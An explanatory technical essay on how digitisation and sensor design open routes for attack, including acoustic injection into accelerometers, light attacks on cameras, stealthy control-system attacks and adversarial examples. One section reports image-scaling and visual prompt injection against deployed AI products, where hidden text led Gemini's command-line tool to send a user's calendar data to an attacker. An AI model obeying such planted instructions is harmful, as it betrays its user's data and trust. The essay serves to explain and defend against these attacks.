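On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth pitched nose-down twice at about 37,000 feet without any command from the pilots. The first pitch-down threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final account, *In-flight upset*, in 2011.

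The aircraft had three units that measured its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight computers compared the three values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of these differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the new data and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false reading, or spike. But one unit sent many spikes, some of them 1.2 seconds apart. According to FlightGlobal, the computers treated a spike that arrived just after the 1.2 seconds as valid data and pushed the nose down in response.

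The unit's processor had probably labelled the value of another quantity as the angle of attack, though the investigators could not establish what triggered this. It was not a rounding error in a converter, and faster sampling or more bits would not have prevented it. No reasonable allowance for noise in an angle-of-attack error budget would have covered it, and such budgets tend to leave out sudden jumps of this kind.

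The accident is more useful as evidence about rare coincidences. According to the ATSB, it was the only known case of this design limitation affecting a flight in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft, and that rate was within what certification allowed for an effect of this severity. Testing could not realistically have found the problem, because showing with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 28 million hours takes about 84 million hours of testing without seeing it. One event is also a poor basis for estimating the rate. If the true rate were three times as high, there would still be about a one in five chance of seeing no more than one case in 28 million hours.

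The coincidence also became much more likely once the unit had failed. The fault in the unit had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, but on this flight the matching spikes caused a second dive less than three minutes after the first. An engineer who multiplied the spikes' small probabilities as if they were independent would have badly underestimated the danger, because the first spike was evidence that more were coming.

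Airbus fixed the logic instead of calculating a better probability. According to ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm*, the new software no longer relies on a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. It checks whether each unit's readings are consistent over time and rejects any unit that fails for the rest of the flight. The spacing of the spikes therefore no longer matters, whether it is accidental or deliberate.

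## How can an attacker use what digitising discards?

An attacker can look for a harmful signal that leaves the same digital record as a harmless one. Sound can make a motionless accelerometer register a steady acceleration, an image can turn into a different one when software shrinks it, and a vehicle can swerve between readings that all look normal. Researchers have demonstrated attacks like these in laboratories, in simulations and on commercial AI products. But many attacks on sensors would also work on analogue equipment, so digitising is responsible for only some of them.

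### Sound that reads as motion

The accelerometer in a phone or drone contains a tiny mass on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind, and the chip turns its displacement into a voltage. Sound waves also push the mass. The effect is normally negligible, but at the mass's resonant frequency, the rate at which it naturally vibrates, the pushes build up. The voltage then represents

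s(t) + A cos(2πFt + φ),

where s(t) is the true acceleration, F is the frequency of the sound, A depends on its loudness and φ is its phase, the point in the cycle where the wave starts.

In *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses*, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen (2019) use the term "out-of-band signal injection" for all attacks that make a sensor respond to something it was not meant to measure, so that its record no longer matches the physical quantity. Holding a flame to a thermometer doesn't count, because the thermometer still reports its own temperature correctly.

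In *WALNUT* (2017), Trippel, Weisse and colleagues tested 20 accelerometer models from five makers, two units of each. They played loud tones near the motionless sensors and counted a model as affected if its reading shifted or fluctuated by at least 0.1 g, a tenth of the acceleration due to gravity. They found two separate weaknesses.

One was in the anti-aliasing filter. In 15 models, or 75%, the filter let through some of the tone, and the converter then sampled it far too slowly. If the tone completes exactly N turns between samples, the nth reading contains

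A cos(2πNn + φ) = A cos φ,

which is the same every time. The sensor reports a constant acceleration, just as a 100 Hz vibration looked like a steady push to a sensor taking 100 readings a second. An attacker who slowly changes φ can move the false reading anywhere between −A and A. To demonstrate this, Trippel and colleagues made the readings of several sensors trace out the word "WALNUT".

An analogue machine receiving the same voltage would get a rapid vibration that averages to zero, not a steady push. Another filter could remove the vibration, and a heavy mechanism would hardly respond to it. Sampling makes the vibration look like a steady push, and no software can tell the two apart from those samples.

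The other weakness, in the amplifier, affected 13 models (65%). A strong vibration can exceed the amplifier's range, and the amplifier may then cut off one side of the wave more than the other. Suppose the wave swings between −2 g and 2 g, and the amplifier cuts off everything above 1 g but nothing below zero. The wave's average then shifts from zero to about −0.22 g. The filter correctly removes the vibration and passes on the average, and the converter records it accurately.

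This attack does not depend on aliasing, so faster sampling or more bits would not prevent it. A fully analogue machine with the same amplifier would also register the false push.

The two weaknesses overlapped a good deal.

| Weakness | Models |
|---|---|
| Filter and amplifier | 11 |
| Filter only | 4 |
| Amplifier only | 2 |
| Neither | 3 |

The amplifier weakness gave an attacker more lasting control than aliasing did, because the false reading did not depend on when the converter took its samples. The aliasing attack worked for only a second or two on the digital sensors, because their converters did not sample at exactly regular intervals. It worked for tens of seconds on two analogue sensors connected to a more accurate converter, so better digitising made this attack easier to sustain.

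The five models made mainly for cars resisted the sound best. Three showed no effect, and the other two had only the amplifier weakness, with false readings of at most 0.15 g. But a model typically used in car alarms and hill-start assistance gave false readings of up to 1.3 g, and one used in defence and aerospace reached 7.9 g. These figures are for bare sensors beside a loudspeaker. Inside a vehicle or an aircraft, the casing would block some of the sound.

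Trippel and colleagues fooled two complete systems. They made a fitness band count 3,000 steps an hour when nobody was walking, and they steered a toy car by playing music on the phone whose motion controlled the car.

### When the clock drifts

A finished product is harder to attack, partly because the attacker cannot see the sensor's readings and partly because the sensor's clock drifts. If a tone completes about N cycles between readings, a change of Δ in the sampling rate shifts the alias by NΔ. For example, suppose a sensor takes 100 readings a second and the tone completes 100 cycles between readings. If the clock then runs fast by one part in 10,000, the sensor takes an extra 0.01 readings a second and the alias shifts by 1 Hz. The false reading, which had been constant, now swings back and forth once a second, and software may dismiss it as shaking.

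Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Injected and Delivered*, found that an attacker can still make use of the swinging signal. The tone vibrates many times between two readings, so the attacker can change its strength from one reading to the next, strengthening the readings that point one way and weakening those that point the other. Software works out a device's heading by adding up the rotation its gyroscope measures over time, so a lopsided signal makes the calculated heading drift steadily to one side.

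In tests on 25 devices, sound affected 23 and gave the researchers some control over 17. They drove the motors of self-balancing scooters, turned the view in virtual-reality headsets and misled a phone's navigation app. An analogue circuit that added up the same vibration would get almost nothing, because successive pushes in opposite directions cancel out. The software has only sparse samples, which don't capture that cancellation.

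### Where in the sensor the false signal arises

Xiao and colleagues sort such weaknesses by component and by the kind of signal that exploits them. An out-of-range signal is the kind the sensor measures, but too strong or at the wrong frequency, such as ultrasound reaching a microphone meant for speech. A cross-field signal is a different physical kind, such as sound that moves an accelerometer or laser light that moves a microphone's membrane.

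| Component | What goes wrong | Example | Would it fool analogue equipment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transducer | Responds to the wrong kind of signal | Laser light of varying strength acts on a microphone like a voice | Yes |
| Transducer | Saturates | A laser blinds a camera | Yes |
| Wiring | Acts as an antenna | Radio signals disturb an implanted heart device | Yes |
| Amplifier | Distorts strong or fast signals | Ultrasound becomes a voice command | Yes |
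| Filter | Weakens fast signals too little | An accelerometer's resonant tone gets through | Only in part, since the tone remains a rapid vibration |
| Converter | Samples too slowly for the signal it receives | The resonant tone becomes a steady push | No |

The ultrasound attack works because a real amplifier's output is not exactly proportional to its input. It also contains a small part proportional to the square of the input. Squaring a tone of strength m gives

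m² cos²(2πFt) = m²/2 + (m²/2) cos(4πFt).

A filter removes the second term, which oscillates faster than the original tone. The first term follows the strength of the tone, so if that strength rises and falls in the pattern of a spoken command, the microphone records something close to the command, although nobody in the room hears it.

The most alarming example is the heart device. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cite experiments in which weak radio signals made such devices withhold the pulses that keep a heart beating in time, or deliver a shock. They also explain that encryption can't help, because it can protect the numbers a sensor sends but can't show that the voltage in front of the converter came from the quantity the sensor was meant to measure.

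Only the last row of the table requires sampling, and some faults inside a converter don't belong in that row. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point out that converters contain amplifiers and protective diodes, which can distort a fast signal just as other analogue circuits can. Replacing a digital sensor with an analogue one would therefore remove only one of several routes of attack.

These attacks vary widely in how practical they are. Xiao and colleagues report that sound has disturbed motion sensors from at most 7.7 metres away, and that most radio attacks worked only within a metre. Lasers have reached microphones from 25 metres, though at such distances they usually need a fixed mount. In 2019, Giechaskiel and Rasmussen knew of no such attack openly carried out outside a laboratory. However, makers usually test sensors with signals of the intended kind, so these weaknesses rarely appear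 in data sheets, and engineers who rely on data sheets may not know about them.

### Tampered sensors

An attacker with access to the supply chain can create a weakness instead of searching for one. In *SenTrojan*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built hidden weaknesses into the analogue circuits of 14 sensors based on six different physical principles. In one version, a small added circuit corrupts the sensor's output when a particular physical signal arrives. In the other, the attacker changes the values of existing parts so that the sensor distorts certain inputs much more than it should.

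The triggers activated the hidden weaknesses more than 95% of the time on average. Before activation, the readings were over 97% similar to normal ones, and the sensors' drift, noise floor and response time differed by less than 5% on average. A buyer who checked only these properties could easily accept a sensor with a hidden weakness.

This attack would work equally well in a machine with no converter, because it tampers with the analogue part of the sensor. It also weakens one of the earlier remedies for aliasing, because an engineer can rely on a filter measurement only for units with the same circuit as the one tested in the laboratory.

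### Light timed to the camera's rows

Most cameras expose the rows of their sensor one after another, which is why telephone poles leaned in the film from the Japanese train. Under a flickering lamp, different rows also receive different amounts of light. If each row starts a time d after the one above it and collects light for a time e, row r receives

∫ L(t) dt, with t running from r·d to r·d + e,

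where L(t) is the brightness of the lamp. The lamp's changes over time become stripes across the picture. If the lamp flickers too fast for people to notice, they see a steady light while the camera records bright and dark bands, or coloured ones if the lamp changes colour.

As with the pulsing traffic light, an exposure lasting a whole number of flicker cycles avoids the problem, and a short one makes it worse.

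Several teams developed this into an attack. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used rapidly changing light to make a neural network misclassify an object in a single picture as a class chosen in advance. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) applied the effect to two video datasets and hid up to 75% of the objects from one of the two detectors it tested. In *Rolling Colors*, Yan, Xu and colleagues aimed a laser at the camera itself to place a stripe of colour over a traffic light in the image, which could make a network read red as green or green as red.

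One wrong frame is unlikely to mislead a car for long, so in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried to keep the stripes on a traffic sign the same from frame to frame. This is difficult because the stripes drift up or down the picture if the light's flicker doesn't match the camera's frame rate, and because the sign grows and moves in the picture as the car approaches. Their system tracked the car and adjusted the light to match.

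Guo and colleagues tested the attack on a camera that appears in the reference design of Apollo, the self-driving platform of the Chinese company Baidu. In outdoor tests, the attack made the network misread the sign in up to 94% of frames, although the attacker couldn't choose which wrong sign it reported. Another version let the attacker choose and succeeded up to 97% of the time, but the attacker first had to attach a device to the victim's car. For both versions, the attacker needed details of the camera and a working copy of the network that reads signs.

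The stripes appear because the camera exposes its rows at different times, not because it rounds or stores numbers. A film camera whose shutter sweeps a narrow slit across the film can record similar bands. A manufacturer can avoid them by using a digital camera that exposes all its rows together.

### Cameras that merge several exposures

Many cameras handle glare by taking a short and a long exposure in quick succession and merging them. The short exposure preserves detail in the bright parts of the scene, and the long one preserves detail in the dark parts. The merging software assumes that the light stayed the same throughout.

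Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke that assumption with a pulsed light. The pulses overlap the camera's exposures unequally, so the exposures record the same scene inconsistently. The added light can make the picture darker. Suppose light from a patch of road produces 10 electrons in a pixel during the short exposure and 160 during the long one, and a pulse fills the pixel during the long exposure only. Software that discards full pixels is left with the 10 electrons, too few to show the road clearly.

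The researchers tested eight cameras, and the results varied with how each maker processes images. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro were extremely dark, as were about a third of those from a home security camera. The security camera responded in all ten trials as if visibility were poor. It never did so under a steady light or one that flashed at random rates.

They also tried the attack on a stationary camera running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In 23% of frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone became severely dark, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by up to 91%. The display also stopped showing the system's planned path. Domeke and colleagues don't claim to know which part of the software caused this, and they did not test a moving car. The attack was strongest at short range, in dim surroundings and with the light pointing almost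 straight at the camera.

Again, the weak point is that the camera records the scene at separate moments and combines the exposures as if nothing had changed in between. Combining two film exposures could cause the same error. Sensors that capture the short and long exposures at the same moment, for instance with two photodiodes in each pixel, have no such gap, so Domeke and colleagues left them out of the study.

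### Pictures that change when software shrinks them

Image-recognition software often shrinks a picture before a network processes it. This samples the picture again, so the aliasing problem returns. If software reduces a picture from 4,096 pixels across to 512, each pixel in the small picture represents an 8-by-8 block of the original. The simplest method copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other 63. An attacker who controls the copied pixels, 1.6% of the original, therefore controls everything the network receives, while a person looking at the original sees mainly the other pixels.

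Smoother methods don't necessarily solve this. Two common ones calculate each new pixel from the nearest 4 or 16 old ones, so unless the software filters the picture first, they still leave out most of the 64. *Seeing is Not Believing*, a 2019 security paper, described pictures that turn into something else when software shrinks them. In 2020, Erwin Quiring and colleagues analysed why shrinking allows this and proposed a defence.

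The attacks in those papers targeted programs that label pictures. More recent AI systems also read text in pictures and may act on it, so an attacker can hide instructions in a picture, a form of prompt injection. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), a report by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but contain readable instructions once the software has shrunk them. The attack worked on several deployed products, including Google's Gemini, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark.

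In one demonstration, a user gave such a picture to Gemini's command-line program, and the hidden text led the program to send the user's calendar data to the attacker. This worked because a connected tool could act without the user's approval. Vertex AI Studio, another Google product, displayed the original picture rather than the small one the model received, so a careful user would have had no reason to suspect anything. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a conference talk, extends the idea to audio conversion and other preparatory steps.

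An attacker can also refine a picture by trial and error. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) report that adjusting each picture according to the target model's responses succeeded 84.5% of the time, compared with 32.1% for pictures they left unadjusted.

In these cases the full-size picture still contains all the evidence, unlike an accelerometer's samples, so software could compare it with the shrunken version. A system that never resampled the picture would not be fooled. The attack relies on careless shrinking that favours a few pixels, and averaging all 64 would prevent it.

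### Words hidden in coarse patterns

Averaging does not help if the hidden message is in the picture's coarse pattern. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, generated pictures of busy textures, such as woven cloth and dense leaves, that contain words formed by large areas of light and dark. The texture masks the words at full size, but shrinking the picture removes the texture. They counted an attack as successful if a model reported the words in the small picture but not in the 512-pixel-wide original. The table shows results averaged over four commercial models and 300 pictures.

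| Width after shrinking | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 pixels | 58.75% |
| 128 pixels | 17.68% |
| 224 pixels | 6.85% |
| 336 pixels | 5.60% |

The effect is therefore large only when the software shrinks a picture drastically. In a separate test, the success rate was 68%, and it stayed between 67% and 69% when the software averaged whole blocks of pixels or blurred the picture first. Both steps weaken aliasing, so aliasing can't be the explanation. The words are already in the original, so they might also be readable to a person who stepped back, or in a picture from an analogue camera slightly out of focus.

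An AI agent can also read hidden words without obeying them. Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages that AI agents were using. One agent, Gemini-3-Flash, reported the hidden words in 68% of cases, compared with 37% for a simpler kind of picture. But it took an action that served the attacker in only 4% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the simpler kind. GPT-4o took such actions in 3.7% and 1.7% of cases. Each figure is based on 300 cases, so the differences in actions are only five or six cases and could partly be chance.

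Shrinking attacks are less of a threat to a car's cameras because the attacker has to control particular pixels in a file. The lens would blur a pattern on a roadside sign, and the pattern would fall on different pixels in every frame. Coarse hidden patterns would survive the blurring and movement better, but Zhao and colleagues tested image files, not photographs of printed signs.

### Harm between the samples

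So far the attacker has made a safe situation look different from what it is. An attacker who controls a machine's movements can do the opposite and make a disturbed machine look normal. If a sensor reads a position once a second, at whole seconds, an oscillation of

A sin(2πt)

is zero at every reading, no matter how large A is.

Suppose a sensor reads a trolley's position once a second, but the motor that sets its speed accepts a new command every half-second. An attacker who has broken into the link to the motor adds 10 metres a second to the first command after a reading and subtracts 10 from the second. The trolley moves 5 metres away from where it should be and returns just in time for the next reading. The two changes only have to cancel out, so the attacker can choose how far the trolley strays.

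Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *A Zero-stealthy Attack for Sampled-data Control Systems via Input Redundancy*, proved a general version of this for linear systems, in which doubling every cause doubles every effect. They compare the attacked system with the same system left alone, over a cycle after which the timing of commands and readings repeats. The attack is possible under three conditions:

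1. Some set of extra commands, not all zero, leaves every reading in the cycle unchanged.
2. At least one such set still moves the system at some moment in the cycle.
3. Further commands can cancel, in the readings, whatever disturbance the previous cycle left behind.

An attacker who knows the system completely, including the timing of its sensors and actuators, can then make the disturbance exceed any chosen size in every cycle without changing any reading. No alarm that relies only on those readings and the controller's commands can detect the attack.

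The first condition holds whenever the attacker can choose more commands than there are readings to match. If a system has p actuator inputs that update every Tₐ seconds and q sensor outputs that it samples every Tₛ seconds, this means

p/Tₐ > q/Tₛ.

Faster actuators or more inputs than outputs help the attacker, but what matters is whether commands outnumber readings over the same period. Kim and colleagues simulated the X-38, a prototype vehicle for bringing astronauts back to Earth, which has 3 inputs and 9 outputs. Its actuators update four times for every sensor reading, so the attacker can choose 12 commands for every 9 readings. In another simulation, the sensor took five readings for every two actuator updates, but the system had three inputs and one output, so the attacker could choose six commands for every five readings. In both simulations, the real motion drifted increasingly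 far from normal while the readings looked normal.

Designers often make actuators faster than sensors on purpose, because it improves control, so this opening can come from good engineering.

The proof assumes that the attacker has an exact model, knows when each sample is taken and controls the actuator commands. Someone with all of that could do great harm without hiding it. When Kim and colleagues gave the attacker a sampling rate that was wrong by one part in a thousand, the readings gradually moved away from normal. They also left out limits on what the actuators can do. A trolley whose motor can add no more than 10 metres a second to its speed can't go further than 5 metres off course between readings.

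A single extra reading at an unexpected moment would expose the trolley's deviation, and a continuous analogue monitor would detect it immediately. But continuous monitoring does not stop every attack that relies on a system having more inputs than outputs. If a boat has one thruster for forward motion and one for sideways motion, and its only sensor measures forward motion, an attacker can push it sideways indefinitely without being detected, even if the sensor is analogue.

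### Hidden motions that sampling creates

An attacker can sometimes hide motion from a sensor even when there is one reading for every command. Suppose a puck slides on frictionless ice, and a controller reads its position once a second and immediately sets the force on it. The puck leaves the zero mark at 1 metre a second, and a constant force slows it by 2 metres a second every second. It travels 25 centimetres, stops, and is back at zero after exactly one second, moving at the same speed in the opposite direction. If the force then reverses, the puck does the same on the other side, so every reading is zero.

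This motion never grows. It does grow if the command is one step further removed from the position and sets how quickly the acceleration changes. The readings can then all be zero if the whole motion is multiplied by λ from one second to the next, where

λ² + 4λ + 1 = 0.

One solution is λ = −2 − √3, or about −3.73, so every second the motion reverses and becomes about 3.73 times as large. A displacement of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to about half a metre in ten seconds.

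Engineers call such a value of λ a zero of the system, and call the zero unstable if the motion grows. Tsukamoto, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robust Optimal Network Topology Switching for Zero Dynamics Attacks* that sampling a continuous system can add zeros. They report that at least one new zero is always unstable if three or more such steps separate the command from the measurement. In theory, these hidden motions exist even if the readings determine the system's state in normal operation.

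An attack of this type leaves a small trace, because something has to start the puck moving. Kim and colleagues note that the attacker has to keep this first disturbance too small to set off an alarm. The attacker also can't choose how fast the motion grows, since that depends on the system. The attack they constructed leaves no trace in the readings and can grow as fast as the attacker likes.

A continuous monitor would detect the puck's motion, because something whose measured position never changes has no speed or acceleration. But some systems have unstable zeros even without sampling. Tsukamoto and colleagues give the example of a pole balanced on a cart, with a sensor that measures only the cart's position. An attacker can push the cart with just enough force to keep it still while the pole falls over. A faster or fully analogue sensor on the cart would not reveal the attack, but a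 sensor on the pole would.

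## Can the loss be bounded against an attacker?

Engineers can bound the loss against an attacker only if something limits what the attacker can do. Each rounding error is at most half a step, even when an attacker chooses the signal, but the attacker can make thousands of these errors push a decision in the same direction.

Suppose a program judges whether a picture contains a pedestrian by multiplying each of 150,528 inputs (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) by a weight and adding up the results. The weights are all about 0.01 in size, some positive and some negative. Each input lies between 0 and 1 and has 256 levels, so rounding changes it by at most 1/510. If the rounding errors are random, most of them cancel, and the score typically shifts by

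0.01 × √150,528 × (1/255)/√12 ≈ 0.004.

If every error has the sign that raises the score, the shift is

0.01 × 150,528 × (1/510) ≈ 3.

Random and aligned errors have the same limit on each input, but aligned errors shift the score 672 times as far. If the program turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)), a score of 2 means an 88% chance of a pedestrian. Random errors would change that by about 0.04 percentage points, while errors aligned to lower the score could cut it to 27%.

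An attacker can hardly control a camera's rounding errors, because noise determines which way a borderline value rounds. But the attacker can change the light at each pixel by half a step in the right direction, and the noise won't cancel these changes because it has no preferred direction. A 12-bit converter would reduce the largest aligned rounding error from 3 to 0.18, but the same changes in light would still shift the score by 3. An analogue circuit with the same weights would be just as vulnerable to them.

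Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of its range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer when every pixel value changes by less than that. They changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, by changing each pixel value by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts it to real numbers.

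Training with random noise is poor preparation for such an attack. On handwritten digits, a network without special training misread 89.4% of the altered pictures. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training on deliberately altered pictures reduced it to 17.9%.

The weighted-sum calculation shows how small changes can add up, but it can't predict how far a particular network's score will move, because real networks are not simple weighted sums. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found strong non-linear behaviour even close to an input, and more of it in the attacker's direction than in random directions.

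### Rounding more coarsely on purpose

If attackers exploit fine detail, a designer might remove it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) proposed reducing the number of colour levels before classification, on the hypothesis that this would leave attackers fewer opportunities without harming accuracy. Rounding to fewer levels removes a small change to a value in the middle of a step. But a tiny change to a value near the edge of a step can move it to the next level, and with 3 bits that jump is a seventh of the full range.

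Feature squeezing did well against attackers who ignored it. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked it with full knowledge of the network and the defence. They measured distortion as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. On handwritten digits reduced to 1 bit per pixel, they succeeded with every picture, but the average distortion rose from 1.38 to 3.86. At 2 bits they succeeded with 99% of pictures at a distortion of 1.69, and from 3 bits upwards the defence made almost no difference.

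On small colour photographs, rounding to 3 bits raised the distortion an attacker needed from 0.214 to 0.945. The typical change in each value rose from about one level out of 255 to about four, which He and colleagues still considered imperceptible. A detector that combined coarse rounding with smoothing, and raised an alarm when the model gave different answers for different versions of a picture, was not much stronger than coarse rounding alone. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) also reported attacks that got past the combined detector.

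### Answers that provably cannot change

Later defences limit how fast the classifier's output can change. If the gap between its two highest scores is g, and that gap changes by at most L (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of change in the input, no input change smaller than g/L can alter the answer. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and networks with a built-in limit on L as two leading approaches to changes measured as He and colleagues measured them.

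Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains, this also limits the rate of change, whatever network does the classifying. If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the answer cannot change for any alteration smaller than

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂)),

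where Ψ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area below it. With σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 95% and 5%, this radius is 0.82.

Such a radius can cover rounding completely. The 8-bit rounding errors on 150,528 inputs have a combined size of at most √150,528/510, or 0.76, so a radius larger than that guarantees the same answer for the rounded picture as for the exact one, even if every error is aligned against the classifier. With 12 bits the limit is only 0.05, and noise of σ = 0.03 would be enough. Less noise is better because noise of σ = 0.5, half the full range of brightness, hides a lot of real detail from the classifier. The guarantee covers only the stability of the answer, so if the smoothed classifier overlooks a pedestrian in the exact picture, it will also overlook that pedestrian in the rounded one.

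Smoothing is also slow, and its certificates can be wrong. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), which builds the limit into very large networks, smoothing needs thousands to tens of thousands of passes through the network for each picture. At 10,000 passes per picture and 30 pictures a second, a car would need 300,000 passes a second. The paper says smoothing usually keeps false certificates below 0.1%, but argues that even this rate is too high where the guarantee has to be absolute.

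Current methods can still guarantee an answer only against small changes to the input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists results for an earlier method on a standard set of small photographs. That method gave a correct answer, guaranteed not to change, for 69.8% of pictures when the sizes of all the changes to a picture's values added up to at most 0.5. The share fell to 43.7% for a total of 2 and 29.2% for a total of 3. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the worst 8-bit rounding of all 3,072 values in such a picture gives a total of about 6.

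A laser or a pulsed lamp can change the picture by far more than the smoothing radius of 0.82. Turning a patch of 50 by 50 pixels from black to white is a change of 87 on the same scale. To cover attacks on the sensor itself, a guarantee has to limit the signal that reaches the sensor.

### An attacker with a limited voltage

Giechaskiel, Zhang and Rasmussen (2019), in *A Framework for Evaluating Security in the Presence of Signal Injection Attacks*, defined security against an attacker who can send any waveform whose voltage never exceeds a fixed peak. They borrowed their terms from the theory of digital signatures, so each type of security has nearly the opposite name to the attack that breaks it.

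| Type of security | What the attacker cannot do | Attack that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Disturb the readings noticeably beyond ordinary rounding and noise | Existential injection: some disturbance, not necessarily a chosen one |
| Selective | Make one particular false waveform appear in the readings | Selective injection: that waveform |
| Existential | Inject every waveform the converter can represent, since at least one fails | Universal injection: any waveform at all |

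The definition of universal security starts from the largest rounding error, Q, and the noise level N(p), which ordinary noise stays within with probability p. A system is universally secure if, for every waveform the attacker may send,

Pr(error ≥ Q + N(p)) ≤ p, with p = (1 + ε)/2.

Here ε is a number from 0 up to 1, and a system that is secure only for large ε is easier to disturb. Even at the strictest setting, ε = 0, up to half of the readings during an attack can be wrong by any amount. The definition is useful for comparing two circuits, but it isn't a worst-case bound. A system that may act on a single false reading needs a stricter definition.

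Giechaskiel and colleagues injected the spoken command "OK Google, turn on the flashlight" into a smartphone's headphone socket on 26 radio-frequency carriers. The phone woke up in all ten attempts at every frequency, and it carried out the whole command at 23 of them, or 25 with a stronger signal. The injected speech was distorted, but speech recognition tolerates distortion.

In tests, six converters from four manufacturers, with between 8 and 24 bits, all turned an attacker's fast signal into a slow false one. One samples 40,000 times a second, but its input circuit passes frequencies up to about 2.7 million Hz. More bits gave no protection, though some converters were vulnerable only at carefully tuned frequencies.

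These guarantees depend on an assumed limit on the attacker's voltage. A system secure at one voltage is also secure at any lower voltage, but a stronger amplifier or a shorter distance can break the guarantee. Halving the distance has the same effect as doubling the voltage. Shielding raises the voltage an attacker needs, so an engineer can measure how much protection it gives. The braking budget also assumed a limit on the car's closing speed, but brakes and engines restrict that speed, while an attacker's voltage depends on money and determination.

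### What a reading proves

A safety-critical controller must work every time, and its disturbances may follow no known distribution. *A Nonstochastic Information Theory for Communication and State Estimation* (Nair, 2011) therefore defines a measure of information that needs no probabilities, called maximin information. Two possible states of the world belong to the same group if some reading could come from both, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. If there are K groups, the reading carries log₂ K bits of worst-case information, because K is the largest number of groups that a reading can always tell apart with certainty.

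Suppose a sensor measures a distance between 0 and 100 metres with an error of up to half a metre. A reading of 30.45 could come from 30 metres or from 30.9, and a reading of 31.35 could come from 30.9 or from 31.8. Overlaps like these link every distance to every other, so all distances fall into a single group, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Yet if all distances and all errors are equally likely, the reading carries about 6.6 bits of Shannon information.

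Rounding causes this collapse only when there is noise before it. A noise-free 8-bit converter assigns each value to exactly one of 256 levels, so the levels form 256 separate groups and the reading carries 8 bits of worst-case information. Even slight noise before the rounding can push a value near the edge of a step into the neighbouring level. This links each level to the next, so all 256 join into one group and the worst-case information falls to zero.

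A reading with no worst-case information can still be useful, because a reading of 30.45 means that the distance is between 29.95 and 30.95 metres. But such readings can't sort all distances into two classes without risking a mistake at the border. The earlier safety margin, which let the car either brake or drive on between 40 and 41 metres, avoids this problem. With an error of at most 0.4 metres, no reading could come from both a distance below 40 and one above 41. If we leave out the distances in between, two groups remain, and the reading carries exactly the one bit that the decision needs.

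### Links that must never fail

Nair used this measure to determine when a controller can track an unstable system over an unreliable link. The ordinary capacity of a link is the highest rate at which it can carry messages with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Its zero-error capacity, C₀, is the highest rate with no chance of error. Nair proved that C₀ equals the highest rate of worst-case information that the link can carry.

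He then considered a system whose unstable parts grow by factors a₁, a₂ and so on between samples, with disturbances that are bounded but otherwise arbitrary. A controller can keep its estimation error within a fixed limit for all time if

C₀ > log₂ a₁ + log₂ a₂ + …,

and it cannot do so if C₀ is smaller than this sum. The data-rate theorem has the same form, with an error-free bit rate in place of C₀. Ordinary capacity isn't enough because arbitrary disturbances don't average out over time. If one wrong message corrupts the estimate, the error grows, and new disturbances keep creating uncertainty that later messages also have to resolve.

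C₀ is zero for many common models of a link. A link that reverses each bit with a probability of one in a thousand has an ordinary capacity of about 0.99 bits per use, but any sequence of bits could turn into any other, so the receiver can never be certain what was sent. C₀ is also zero for a link that sometimes loses bits, even though every bit that arrives is correct, because an entire message could be lost. It is zero for a link with Gaussian noise because the noise has no maximum size.

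This matters much more when an attacker causes the losses than when they are random. Suppose an error doubles between readings, and the link carries 20 readings a second and loses each one independently with 1% probability. Ten losses in a row would make the error about 1,000 times as large, but they would happen only about once in 160 billion years. The error would eventually pass any limit, as the theorem requires, but this would take too long to matter in practice. A jammer can cause ten losses in a row in half a second.

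Zero-error capacity is positive if the noise has a maximum size and the sender can choose signals far enough apart that noise can't make one look like another. If the noise is always less than half a volt, for example, a sender can use the 11 whole-number voltages from 0 to 10, and the receiver will always identify the right one. This works for a cable between a converter and a computer, but not for the sensor's own measurement, because a pedestrian can be at any distance from the sensor.

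Limiting the number of errors also helps. *State Estimation over Worst-Case Erasure and Symmetric Channels with Memory* (Saberi, Farokhi and Nair, 2019) studies links on which at most d of any n successive symbols go wrong. If the errors are losses that the receiver can see, C₀ is positive whenever d is less than n. If they are changes that the receiver cannot see, C₀ is positive when d is less than half of n, because the sender can repeat each symbol n times and the receiver can take a majority vote.

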